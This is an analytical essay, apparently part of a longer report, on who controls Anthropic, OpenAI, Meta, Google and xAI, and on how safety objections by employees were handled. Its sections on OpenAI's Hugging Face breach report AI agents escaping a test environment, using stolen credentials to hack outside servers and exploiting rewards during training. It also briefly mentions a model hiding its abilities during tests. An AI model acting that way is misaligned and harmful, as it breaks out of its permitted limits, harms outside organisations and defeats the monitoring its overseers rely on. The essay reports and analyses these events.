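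The table cannot show whether founders make these failures more likely, because the right-hand column is almost empty. Suppose that founder-led companies disregarded 300 warnings and other companies disregarded 200. If the founders heeded 700 warnings and the others 800, the odds of a warning being disregarded would be 1.7 times as high under founders:

(300 ÷ 700) ÷ (200 ÷ 800) ≈ 1.7.

But if the founders had heeded 1,700 warnings, the same calculation would give about 0.7, and founders would look safer, even though the known failures are the same in both examples. The bottom row also depends on one very large company in a heavily regulated industry, so it is a poor comparison for a start-up like Theranos.

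Boeing's board could dismiss the chief executive, an option that directors at a founder-controlled company lack. It did so only after 346 people had died, replacing Muilenburg in December 2019, nine months after the second crash. His successor, David Calhoun, was one of the directors who had received Pierson's letters, and he was in charge when the door plug failed four years later. The power to dismiss a chief executive may still deter some leaders from ignoring warnings.

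The FAA could regularly put the questions from Boeing's 2016 survey to certification staff at every manufacturer with delegated certification authority, and record how often staff refused to approve something and what happened next. If enough of those manufacturers had founders in charge, researchers could compare them more fairly with the others, because all of them would be under the same rules and the data would include warnings that companies heeded.

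## Who holds control at the leading AI companies

Founders hold most of the votes at Meta, Google and SpaceX. Anthropic's founders share power with a trust that elects most of the directors. Sam Altman has never had controlling votes at OpenAI, but he returned within days of the board dismissing him in 2023. An employee who objects to releasing a dangerous AI model would therefore need to persuade different people at each company.

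### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 and announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of stock. Ordinary investors get Class A shares with one vote each. A single Class F share, held by a company that seven co-founders formed, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no right to profits. Another class belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects and can remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

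*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that these terms also appear in the final prospectus from November. The trust elects four of the seven directors, although one of those seats needs additional approval. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, which the founders can win with the Class F share alone.

Anthropic's seven founders have a much larger share of the votes than of the equity. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares were about 5% of the company. Together, the founders therefore owned roughly 10% before the offering. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote.

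A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast the Class F vote, so any four of them can control it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public shareholders would decide the outcome. With seven founders, a yes-or-no vote can fail to produce a majority only if someone abstains, but six founders could split three to three.

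The board of almost any company can dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. Four trust-elected directors could therefore dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, even if all seven founders objected. They could not remove him from the board, because he holds one of the seats that the founders' share controls. The trust also needs to keep its seats filled to hold its majority. In early October, one of its four seats had been empty since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left the trust's directors with three votes out of six, and the chief executive could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

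The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. They must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing anyone. Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, chairs its board and is the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that stock exchange rules normally require an independent committee, but exempt Anthropic because the trust controls its board. Advance notice gives a founder an early chance to object to a trustee, though not a veto.

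According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. It mainly chooses directors and gives advice. An employee who persuaded the trustees that a model was dangerous would still need the directors to stop its release.

### How founders and employees can override the trust

For several years, outsiders could not tell how much power Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, under terms that Anthropic had not published. An article quoted in the discussion of that post reported that Anthropic's executives had picked the first five trustees. As late as 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street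 Journal article, said the trust could block major decisions under undisclosed rules. Four days later, Anthropic published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement along with the prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's founders can overrule its Long-Term Benefit Trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes only on certain matters.

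This gives employees unusual power. If the trust's directors backed a safety objection, the founders would need staff support to overrule the trust, and employees who shared the objection could refuse. But most employees own ordinary shares or hope to, and a safety delay could make those shares less valuable. Employees who admire the founders may also trust them over trustees they have never met. According to Rijo, employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor, so an engineer who left for a rival in protest would lose this vote.

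### What happens when Anthropic's founders leave

A founder can lose membership of the founders' company by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to Ya Libnan's reprint of a Reuters article, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The Class F share expires once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days.

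Until then, control can become more concentrated as founders leave, because a majority of those remaining decides the vote. That majority is four of seven founders, three of five, or two of three, so two people could eventually direct 50.1% of the general vote. Unlike the sunsets that Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed, this arrangement has no fixed end date, so Anthropic's founders could keep control for decades if enough of them stayed.

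Once the Class F share is gone, ordinary shareholders will elect the directors the trust does not choose. The board will also divide into three groups with three-year terms, so nobody could replace all the directors at one annual meeting. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after the Class F share is gone. KSL notes that even if someone else acquired the trust's share, Anthropic's public benefit provisions would still bind the directors.

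Those provisions come from Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) considers this status more important than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. But it gives an objecting employee little direct help. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and at a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million would buy about 24,100 Anthropic shares. Some early employees may have that many, but recent hires probably don't.

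### Altman's removal and return at OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Altman among its founders. It later created a business that could raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's directors kept control of it. Neither Altman nor the investors had the votes to replace those directors, so on paper OpenAI was far from founder-controlled.

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. Other investors also pressed for his return. Within five days, OpenAI agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

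OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and used it. But a company whose value lies mostly in its researchers is worth little if they leave. Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign believable, because they could leave and keep working together. They also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging for them to sell some of their shares at a high price. Their support for Altman is therefore weak evidence that they had weighed the directors' concerns and found them mistaken.

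It is also unclear how far this was a dispute about safety. Fortune says safety concerns reportedly contributed to Altman's dismissal. WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI hired to review the events, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal was caused by a breakdown in trust, not by concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the directors may have had trouble judging risk at all, whether or not they disagreed with any particular release.

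Altman resembles the "superstar" chief executives whom Hamdani and Kastiel describe. His power came from employees' loyalty and investors' belief that OpenAI needed him. He did not have controlling votes, but in 2023 he was harder to remove than many chief executives who own more shares.

In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became a public benefit corporation. The foundation received about 26% of the business and, more importantly, the right to appoint and replace its directors. Microsoft got about 27% but no such right. At first, almost the same people sat on both boards, so an employee who appealed from the company's directors to the foundation would mostly have reached the same people.

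In June 2026, Axios expected OpenAI to publish its own share prospectus by the time Anthropic priced its shares. A public offering would give OpenAI more shareholders with a reason to press for profit. Whether they could replace Altman or the directors would depend on how much of its appointment power the foundation kept after the sale.

### Founders' votes at SpaceX, Meta and Google

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in early 2026. SpaceX then sold shares to the public in an offering that, according to Ya Libnan, concentrated power with Musk. He is SpaceX's chief executive, and a Reuters report on its April filing found that he could keep control of the board. Unlike at Tesla, he does not need to rely on friendships with directors.

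Zuckerberg has similar power at Meta, where he rejected the ban on surgery filters that his executives supported.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, through shares with ten votes each. Neither has been chief executive since 2019, and Sundar Pichai now runs the company. Most of its advanced AI research takes place in Google DeepMind, which grew out of a London company that Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. Hassabis still leads the unit and may have a founder's personal authority over its researchers, but he reports to Pichai and does not have a founder's legal power.

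A Google DeepMind employee could therefore take an objection from Hassabis to Pichai, and then to Alphabet's directors. This route has more steps than the others, so the employee has more possible allies, but there are also more people who could block the objection. Page and Brin could in principle overrule Hassabis, Pichai and the directors if the two of them agreed.

The table compares formal powers at the five companies. Altman's return showed that these powers can be a poor guide to what happens in a crisis.

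| Company | Who picks the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Appeal above the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust picks four, founders pick three | Board, where the trust's directors have a majority | Trust-elected directors, then the trustees |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Board, whose members the foundation can replace | Board, then the foundation |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk, in effect | Board, but Musk can keep control of it | Directors who depend on Musk |
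| Meta | Zuckerberg | Board, but Zuckerberg can replace its members | Directors who depend on Zuckerberg |
| Google | Page and Brin, if they agree | Alphabet's board | Alphabet's board, then Page and Brin |

### What these structures protect against

Defenders of these arrangements see investors as the main threat to a company's safety mission. Shareholders who paid $83 a share may want Anthropic to release a profitable model that its researchers consider dangerous. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that Anthropic wanted the extra votes to insulate its founders from such pressure. The prospectus warns investors that the company may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests. Goshen and Hamdani make the same argument for founder control, but to protect a business strategy rather than safety.

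Anthropic has given up revenue by restricting access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, and by choosing not to build image and video generators. But it made both decisions before the Class F share existed, and The Information notes that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before. The decisions show that the founders were willing to forgo some revenue, but not that they needed 50.1% of the votes to do it. They might need those votes now that anyone can buy shares.

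If a safety delay cost Anthropic's shareholders $10 billion, the founders would bear about $1 billion of the loss at their pre-offering ownership, and about $200 million after giving away 80% of their shares. Their low ownership should make a delay easier for them to accept, but it would also reduce what they personally lose if they release a dangerous model and the company's value collapses.

Voting control does not remove financial pressure. Zinner reports that Anthropic has contractual commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, which is about 60% of the $117 billion that Anthropic expects to keep from its share sales. Amazon and Google own large stakes without general voting rights, but they and other suppliers have contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on their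 financing. Google can make some of its funding depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo. There is no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to press for a risky release, but a long delay would reduce revenue while payments continued to fall due.

Voting control also does not free a founder from competitive pressure. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic will not slow its most advanced work alone and thinks the whole industry would have to slow down. A founder who believes this could hear an employee's objection, agree that the model is dangerous, and release it anyway because a less careful rival would otherwise get ahead.

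### Who could overrule the founders

Critics worry more about founders who are wrong. The trust and the founders' company together choose all of Anthropic's directors, so outside shareholders cannot elect any if four founders disagree with them. At Meta and SpaceX, one person has similar power. Shareholders who thought the founder was ignoring a serious danger could sell their shares, complain or perhaps sue, but they could not vote the founder out.

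Replacing founders with independent guardians creates a related problem. After Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, the brand's independent board could still act on its social mission. The law professor Jesse Fried objected, telling Fortune that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed". Fortune compared the arrangement to OpenAI's old structure. Fried's objection also applies to Anthropic's trustees, since they choose their own successors, although the founders and employees can override them.

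The events at OpenAI suggest that Fried's worry is only part of the problem. OpenAI's directors were hard to remove legally, but they gave way within a week. A guardian whom nobody can remove may be dangerous when mistaken, but one who gives way as soon as staff threaten to leave is little help to an employee with a sound objection. The override at Anthropic partly turns this informal power into a rule. That might allow a calmer decision than a mass resignation would, or make it easier for popular founders to get their way.

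Through its trust, Anthropic still gives an objecting employee a majority of directors whom the founders did not elect, unlike Meta and SpaceX. How useful this is depends on what those directors understand. The four trustees in October were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. An engineer who found that a model was hiding its abilities during tests would have to explain this to directors chosen by these trustees, and the founders arguing the other side would usually know far more than the directors about how the model works.

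## What happened to safety objections inside AI companies

Most of what the public knows about safety objections inside AI companies comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI executives reportedly rejected a warning about poor monitoring months before the company's models broke into another firm's servers in July 2026. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers for reasons they dispute. At Anthropic, a researcher resigned in protest, and colleagues still at the company publicly agreed with him. These events are mostly evidence about founders' personal authority and commercial pressure. They reveal little about founder control in the strict sense, because Altman has never controlled OpenAI's votes and Anthropic's founders acquired their 50.1% only around the time of its share sale.

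### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, employees who left OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. The news site Vox revealed the terms that month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left without signing, said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back shares anyone had already earned, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained similar terms. OpenAI withdrew the terms and released former employees from their promises.

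A company can silence people with a threat it never carries out. If a former employee has $2 million in vested shares and thinks there is a 5% chance that the company will cancel them over a published criticism, the expected cost of publishing is $100,000. Few people would accept that cost to issue a warning that might change nothing.

OpenAI's exit agreements are the clearest case of suppression at an AI company because the terms were in writing, so readers do not have to infer a motive from the timing of a dismissal. The agreements did not stop an engineer from objecting to a launch while she worked there, but they could stop her from telling outsiders after she left that her managers had overruled her. Silence from people who left before May 2024 is therefore weak evidence that they had no concerns.

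Whistleblowers also complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged employees from taking concerns to regulators. In July 2024, five senators wrote to Altman about the company's "safety and employment practices" (U.S. Senate, 2024). Senator Chuck Grassley sent a further letter asking what OpenAI had changed so that employees could speak to federal regulators without penalty (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024). OpenAI said its policies already protected employees' right to do so. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so the lack of a public result is little evidence either way.

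### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get information they needed for a task.

Two OpenAI employees had warned top executives by email months earlier, according to a New York Times article that The Straits Times reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could launch on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

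OpenAI reportedly answered the employees with a reason, so "overruled" is more accurate than the headline's "ignored." Their written objection reached people who could act on it long before the breach, but the executives' reported reason concerned the schedule and did not address whether the monitoring was adequate. Holmes gave a similar answer at Theranos when she told a manager that she had made a promise to customers.

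The reporters saw messages, which makes their account more reliable than one based on memory alone, but the two employees spoke anonymously and the public cannot read the full exchange. OpenAI responded that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article, adds that employees said Altman was not deeply involved in security and that many daily decisions fell to Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer. Brockman is also a co-founder, but this does not show that he answered the emails.

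OpenAI's technical report on the breach describes other missed chances. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team noticed in late May that models were exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet from a supposedly closed environment. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board, but the evaluation continued. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs.

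These signs may have gone unheeded for a different reason from the emails. If the team that saw the problem in May never told anyone senior, the warning was lost between levels, as happens in any large organisation. If executives heard about it and carried on, they overruled a second warning. Only a record of who received each message, and when, would show which happened.

Better monitoring might well have helped. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that OpenAI ran its new monitors on a replay of the incident and that they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This supports the two employees, but engineers built the new monitors after learning what had gone wrong, so the replay was an easier test than the original incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the evaluation after the alert in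 June.

In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Gary Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of the company, blames greed and argues that OpenAI should replace its management. According to 凤凰网, Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, attributes the weak security to four years of extraordinary growth and a focus on beating competitors. His explanation does not depend on who founded the company, since a professional CEO facing the same competition would also have had a launch date to meet.

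### Four disputed dismissals at OpenAI

In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a vice president of product policy who had opposed its plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised. She said the allegation was false.

The public evidence does not establish whether OpenAI dismissed her because of the complaint or because she had objected to the product. The complaint could have been genuine and still have served as a pretext for removing a critic. It would help to know whether it came before or after her objection, who decided to dismiss her, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints about people who had not objected to anything.

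On 1 October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Balesni worked on ways to test models for misaligned behaviour. Wang helped lead the team that wrote safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

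OpenAI fired three safety researchers and said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what any of the three had done.

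A week later, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking information to the press and say they never believed they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak says he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies while the investigation was under way.
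- Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of trouble. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and says she had asked for the access to end. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

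*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors (2026), quotes the reason Balesni says he heard: he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". If that account is accurate and complete, OpenAI punished contact with the people best placed to check its work. But the account comes from one party to the dispute, and a manager might have said the same thing about someone who had shared trade secrets with those organisations.

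Constantin reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. This is hard to judge because neither side can use the deleted messages as evidence. Many people turn on the setting simply for privacy.

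Koch and his co-authors point out that Altman had recently called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the access that employees have. Then, two days before news of the dismissals, Brockman signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an outside evaluator. The contradiction is less clear than they suggest, because a company can welcome evaluators and still insist on deciding which documents they see. The timing is also weak evidence that the New York Times article of 29 September provoked the dismissals, since an investigation of three people would normally take longer than two days.

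The disagreement over whether OpenAI's policies were clear is narrower and easier to resolve. OpenAI says they were, while the researchers say the policies on the breach investigation were still being written. OpenAI could publish the rules that applied in August and September, with their dates, without revealing secrets. If the rules plainly banned what the researchers did, its case would be much stronger.

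The dismissals may have discouraged other employees from speaking up, even if OpenAI was right. In their letter, the researchers say that former colleagues have become afraid to speak and no longer know "where the line is". The researchers are hardly neutral, but Morrison and Milliken's theory predicts this reaction when an employer punishes someone without explaining why. The researchers ask OpenAI to state how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whether or not the dismissals were fair.

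Republican state attorneys general had already demanded in August that OpenAI protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful activity, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire employees for sharing safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the two employees' warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter. The lawmakers set a deadline of 13 November, but any answers OpenAI has sent do not appear to be public.

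The lawmakers called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers say they were doing authorised work, not exposing wrongdoing. They have not identified a particular warning that OpenAI wanted to suppress. Their dismissal could have been retaliation, ordinary enforcement of confidentiality or the result of confusion over unwritten rules, and the evidence so far does not rule out any of these.

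### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

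Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also quotes his view that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees worried more. He said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

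*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately comment, but had recently said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Altman also supported a voluntary slowdown, according to *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026). In the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), paddo quotes Amodei telling CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

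Coxon and Amodei disagreed about what to do. Coxon had written that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei wrote that slowing down did not mean halting training or technical progress. paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That seems too harsh, because a chief executive who publicly calls his own product a grave danger gives regulators and critics something to use against the company. Amodei did reject Coxon's remedy, but he did so openly and after Coxon had left, which is closer to overruling an objection than to suppressing it.

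The episode is a poor test of how Anthropic treats an employee who tries to stop a particular launch. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He did not reveal a hidden defect or report that a manager had blocked a warning, although the article's headline calls him a whistleblower.

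Hubinger's and Marks's posts are better evidence of tolerance, since both still worked at Anthropic and had something to lose. But Anthropic's founders themselves argue that because AI could be catastrophic, a careful company should be among those leading its development. An employee can therefore warn of catastrophe without disputing that Anthropic should build AI. Stronger evidence would be how Anthropic treated an employee who said publicly that its next model was unsafe and should not be sold.

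Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had been at their companies for years and had presumably received their shares. If people with large unvested holdings wait for them to vest before leaving, a wave of resignations may partly reflect vesting dates. In February of that year, Anthropic's safeguards research lead, Mrinank Sharma, had already resigned with a letter saying that "the world is in peril", according to The State of AI.

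### Objections that changed what companies did

Researchers have also got their way, at least on politics. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California on independent audits.

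OpenAI welcomed the internal debate but said its positions ultimately depended on what it was seeing in its own technology. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had also adapted to a political backlash and wanted to shape rules they could no longer avoid. Employees who had argued for the same outcome might give themselves too much credit. On the other hand, a source close to the Trump administration, who had no reason to flatter the researchers, complained that they had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington.

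A company gives up more by pausing a model's development than by changing its position on a bill. On 28 July, Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The same day, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies released a letter calling for US government action. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Nolan, who puts the eventual number above 1,300, says the signatories wanted tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

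Nolan also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training partly in response to the letter. That is uncertain, because Altman announced OpenAI's pause on the day the letter came out and gave the breach as the reason. But executives may have known about the letter beforehand, since their own colleagues were signing it. The signatories included a chief scientist and a founder, and many of the people in charge wanted someone to slow the whole industry down, so the letter was not simply a protest by staff against their bosses.

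The pause did not end work on stronger models. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. But by late September it had paused training of its most advanced models and said it would not release one called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网. Giving up a finished product is a sacrifice, but these decisions followed a series of incidents in which OpenAI's models had attacked outside organisations. They are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders respond to harm and weaker evidence that they respond to warnings, since months earlier two employees had asked only for better monitoring and apparently got nothing.

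There is stronger evidence that employees could at least speak. In the letter protesting their dismissal, Korbak and colleagues say that until then they could raise safety concerns at OpenAI and disagree openly, and they had little reason to flatter the company. Curi describes top researchers at the leading companies as outspoken online and says they have repeatedly clashed with company strategy. These accounts differ sharply from the silent workforce that Morrison and Milliken describe. Whether leaders act on concerns may matter more at these companies than whether employees can raise them.

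### Are researchers heard because they can leave?

Leaders may listen to researchers because researchers are hard to replace. Curi reports that pay for the most sought-after has reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and that an OpenAI investor thought AI chief executives had to take safety seriously to keep them. If researchers have influence because of the job market, their success is not evidence of how open a founder is to dissent.

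A simple model shows what such bargaining power can achieve. Suppose n employees object, each has a probability r of leaving if the company refuses, losing one of them costs the company v, and agreeing to their demand costs d. A company that cares only about keeping its staff will agree if

n × r × v > d.

If r = 5% and v = $20 million (both invented figures), each objector adds $1 million to the expected cost of refusing, whether or not the objection is correct. Two employees who ask for a delay that would cost $100 million have almost no leverage, because refusing them has an expected cost of $2 million. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July letter. If all of them asked for the same delay, refusing would have an expected cost of $394 million, and the company would agree.

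The table compares the main episodes by what the company would have given up.

| What employees wanted | Cost of agreeing | Response | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to criticise OpenAI after leaving | Some bad publicity | Threat to vested shares, until May 2024 | Suppressed |
| Better monitoring of OpenAI's tests | Possibly a later launch | Executives reportedly put the schedule first | Overruled |
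| No erotic content in ChatGPT | A new product feature | OpenAI dismissed the executive, citing discrimination | Unresolved |
| Close work with outside evaluators | Some control over information | OpenAI dismissed three researchers, citing its policies | Unresolved |
| No further donation to a political group | Political influence | Brockman dropped the donation | Heeded |
| A possible ban on improving models (Coxon) | Revenue and a lead over rivals | Amodei favoured slowing down without a halt | Overruled |

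The donation and the monitoring fit the model, since many researchers opposed the donation, which was easy to drop, while only two employees are known to have sent the emails about a launch. But ordinary commercial pressure would produce the same pattern, because any company finds it easier to accept objections that require little sacrifice.

The dismissals are a better test of whether rare expertise protects employees. OpenAI removed Korbak, Wang and Balesni even though all three had it and two had led a well-known paper on monitoring AI reasoning, so such expertise clearly does not protect everyone. A company might still value researchers who build models more than those who examine them, because losing a safety researcher does not delay the next product. That would leave the employees whose job is to find dangers with the least bargaining power.

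Leaving is also an awkward threat for a researcher who thinks every leading company is reckless, because moving between OpenAI and Anthropic just gives her skills to a rival. Coxon chose to leave the industry, which few people with his earning power would do. Employees also don't always use their leverage to support caution. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used the threat of a mass departure to bring back a chief executive the directors had dismissed.

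A fall in researchers' pay would help show whether leaders listen because talent is scarce or because they value dissent. If scarcity is the main reason, leaders should become less receptive when researchers are easier to replace. It would also help to compare how one company treats similar warnings from a star researcher and a contractor, because a founder who values dissent for its own sake should take both seriously.

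### Missing evidence from Google, Meta and xAI

Detailed public accounts of safety objections at Google DeepMind, Meta's AI teams and xAI are harder to find. Their employees probably had reasons to object. 凤凰网 reports that Google and Meta have both disclosed incidents in which their models escaped from test environments and attacked other computer systems. Meta employees were among the signatories of the July letter, and Curi reports that Google employees have signed similar letters.

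The shortage of accounts could mean managers at these companies dealt with warnings before anyone felt the need to go public. It could also mean that employees were afraid, or that fewer of them talk to reporters. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic argue freely on social media, so their disputes are easier to see. Former Meta employees also have a reason to be careful, because they have watched the company pursue Sarah Wynn-Williams over her memoir.

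A single founder dominates both Meta and xAI, each in its own case, so their AI teams would offer the most direct evidence about founder control. But OpenAI, where no founder has ever had controlling votes, has the fullest public record of disputes. Counting known cases would therefore make founder control look safer than it may be, because outsiders have seen more of what happens at a company without it.

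## How independent the safety teams at AI companies are

Little is publicly known about individual safety disputes at Google, Meta and xAI, but they and OpenAI have published rules on who assesses a model and who approves its release. OpenAI's rules let the chief executive make the final decision, which only the board can overrule, and the other companies' rules are similar or vaguer. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House they would have internal safety teams, outside auditors and board committees, but each company still chooses who fills these roles.

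### Five questions about independence

Any company can call its safety team independent. Five questions help to check the claim:

- Who appoints the team's head, and who can remove that person?
- To whom does the head report?
- Who sets the team's budget for staff and computing power?
- Can the team stop a release, or only advise against it?
- Can the team reach the board without going through the chief executive?

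If the head of research can fire the head of safety, the head of safety has a reason to soften findings that would delay the research team's model. Computing power matters as much as staff because safety researchers have to run the expensive models they are checking. A team with full authority but too few chips might not finish its tests before the launch. The safety team's route to the board also matters, because a chief executive who briefs the directors can decide what they hear.

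A safety team can be independent in some ways but not in others. It might have a generous budget but no power to stop anything, or direct access to directors whom a founder can replace.

### Closures and reorganisations at OpenAI

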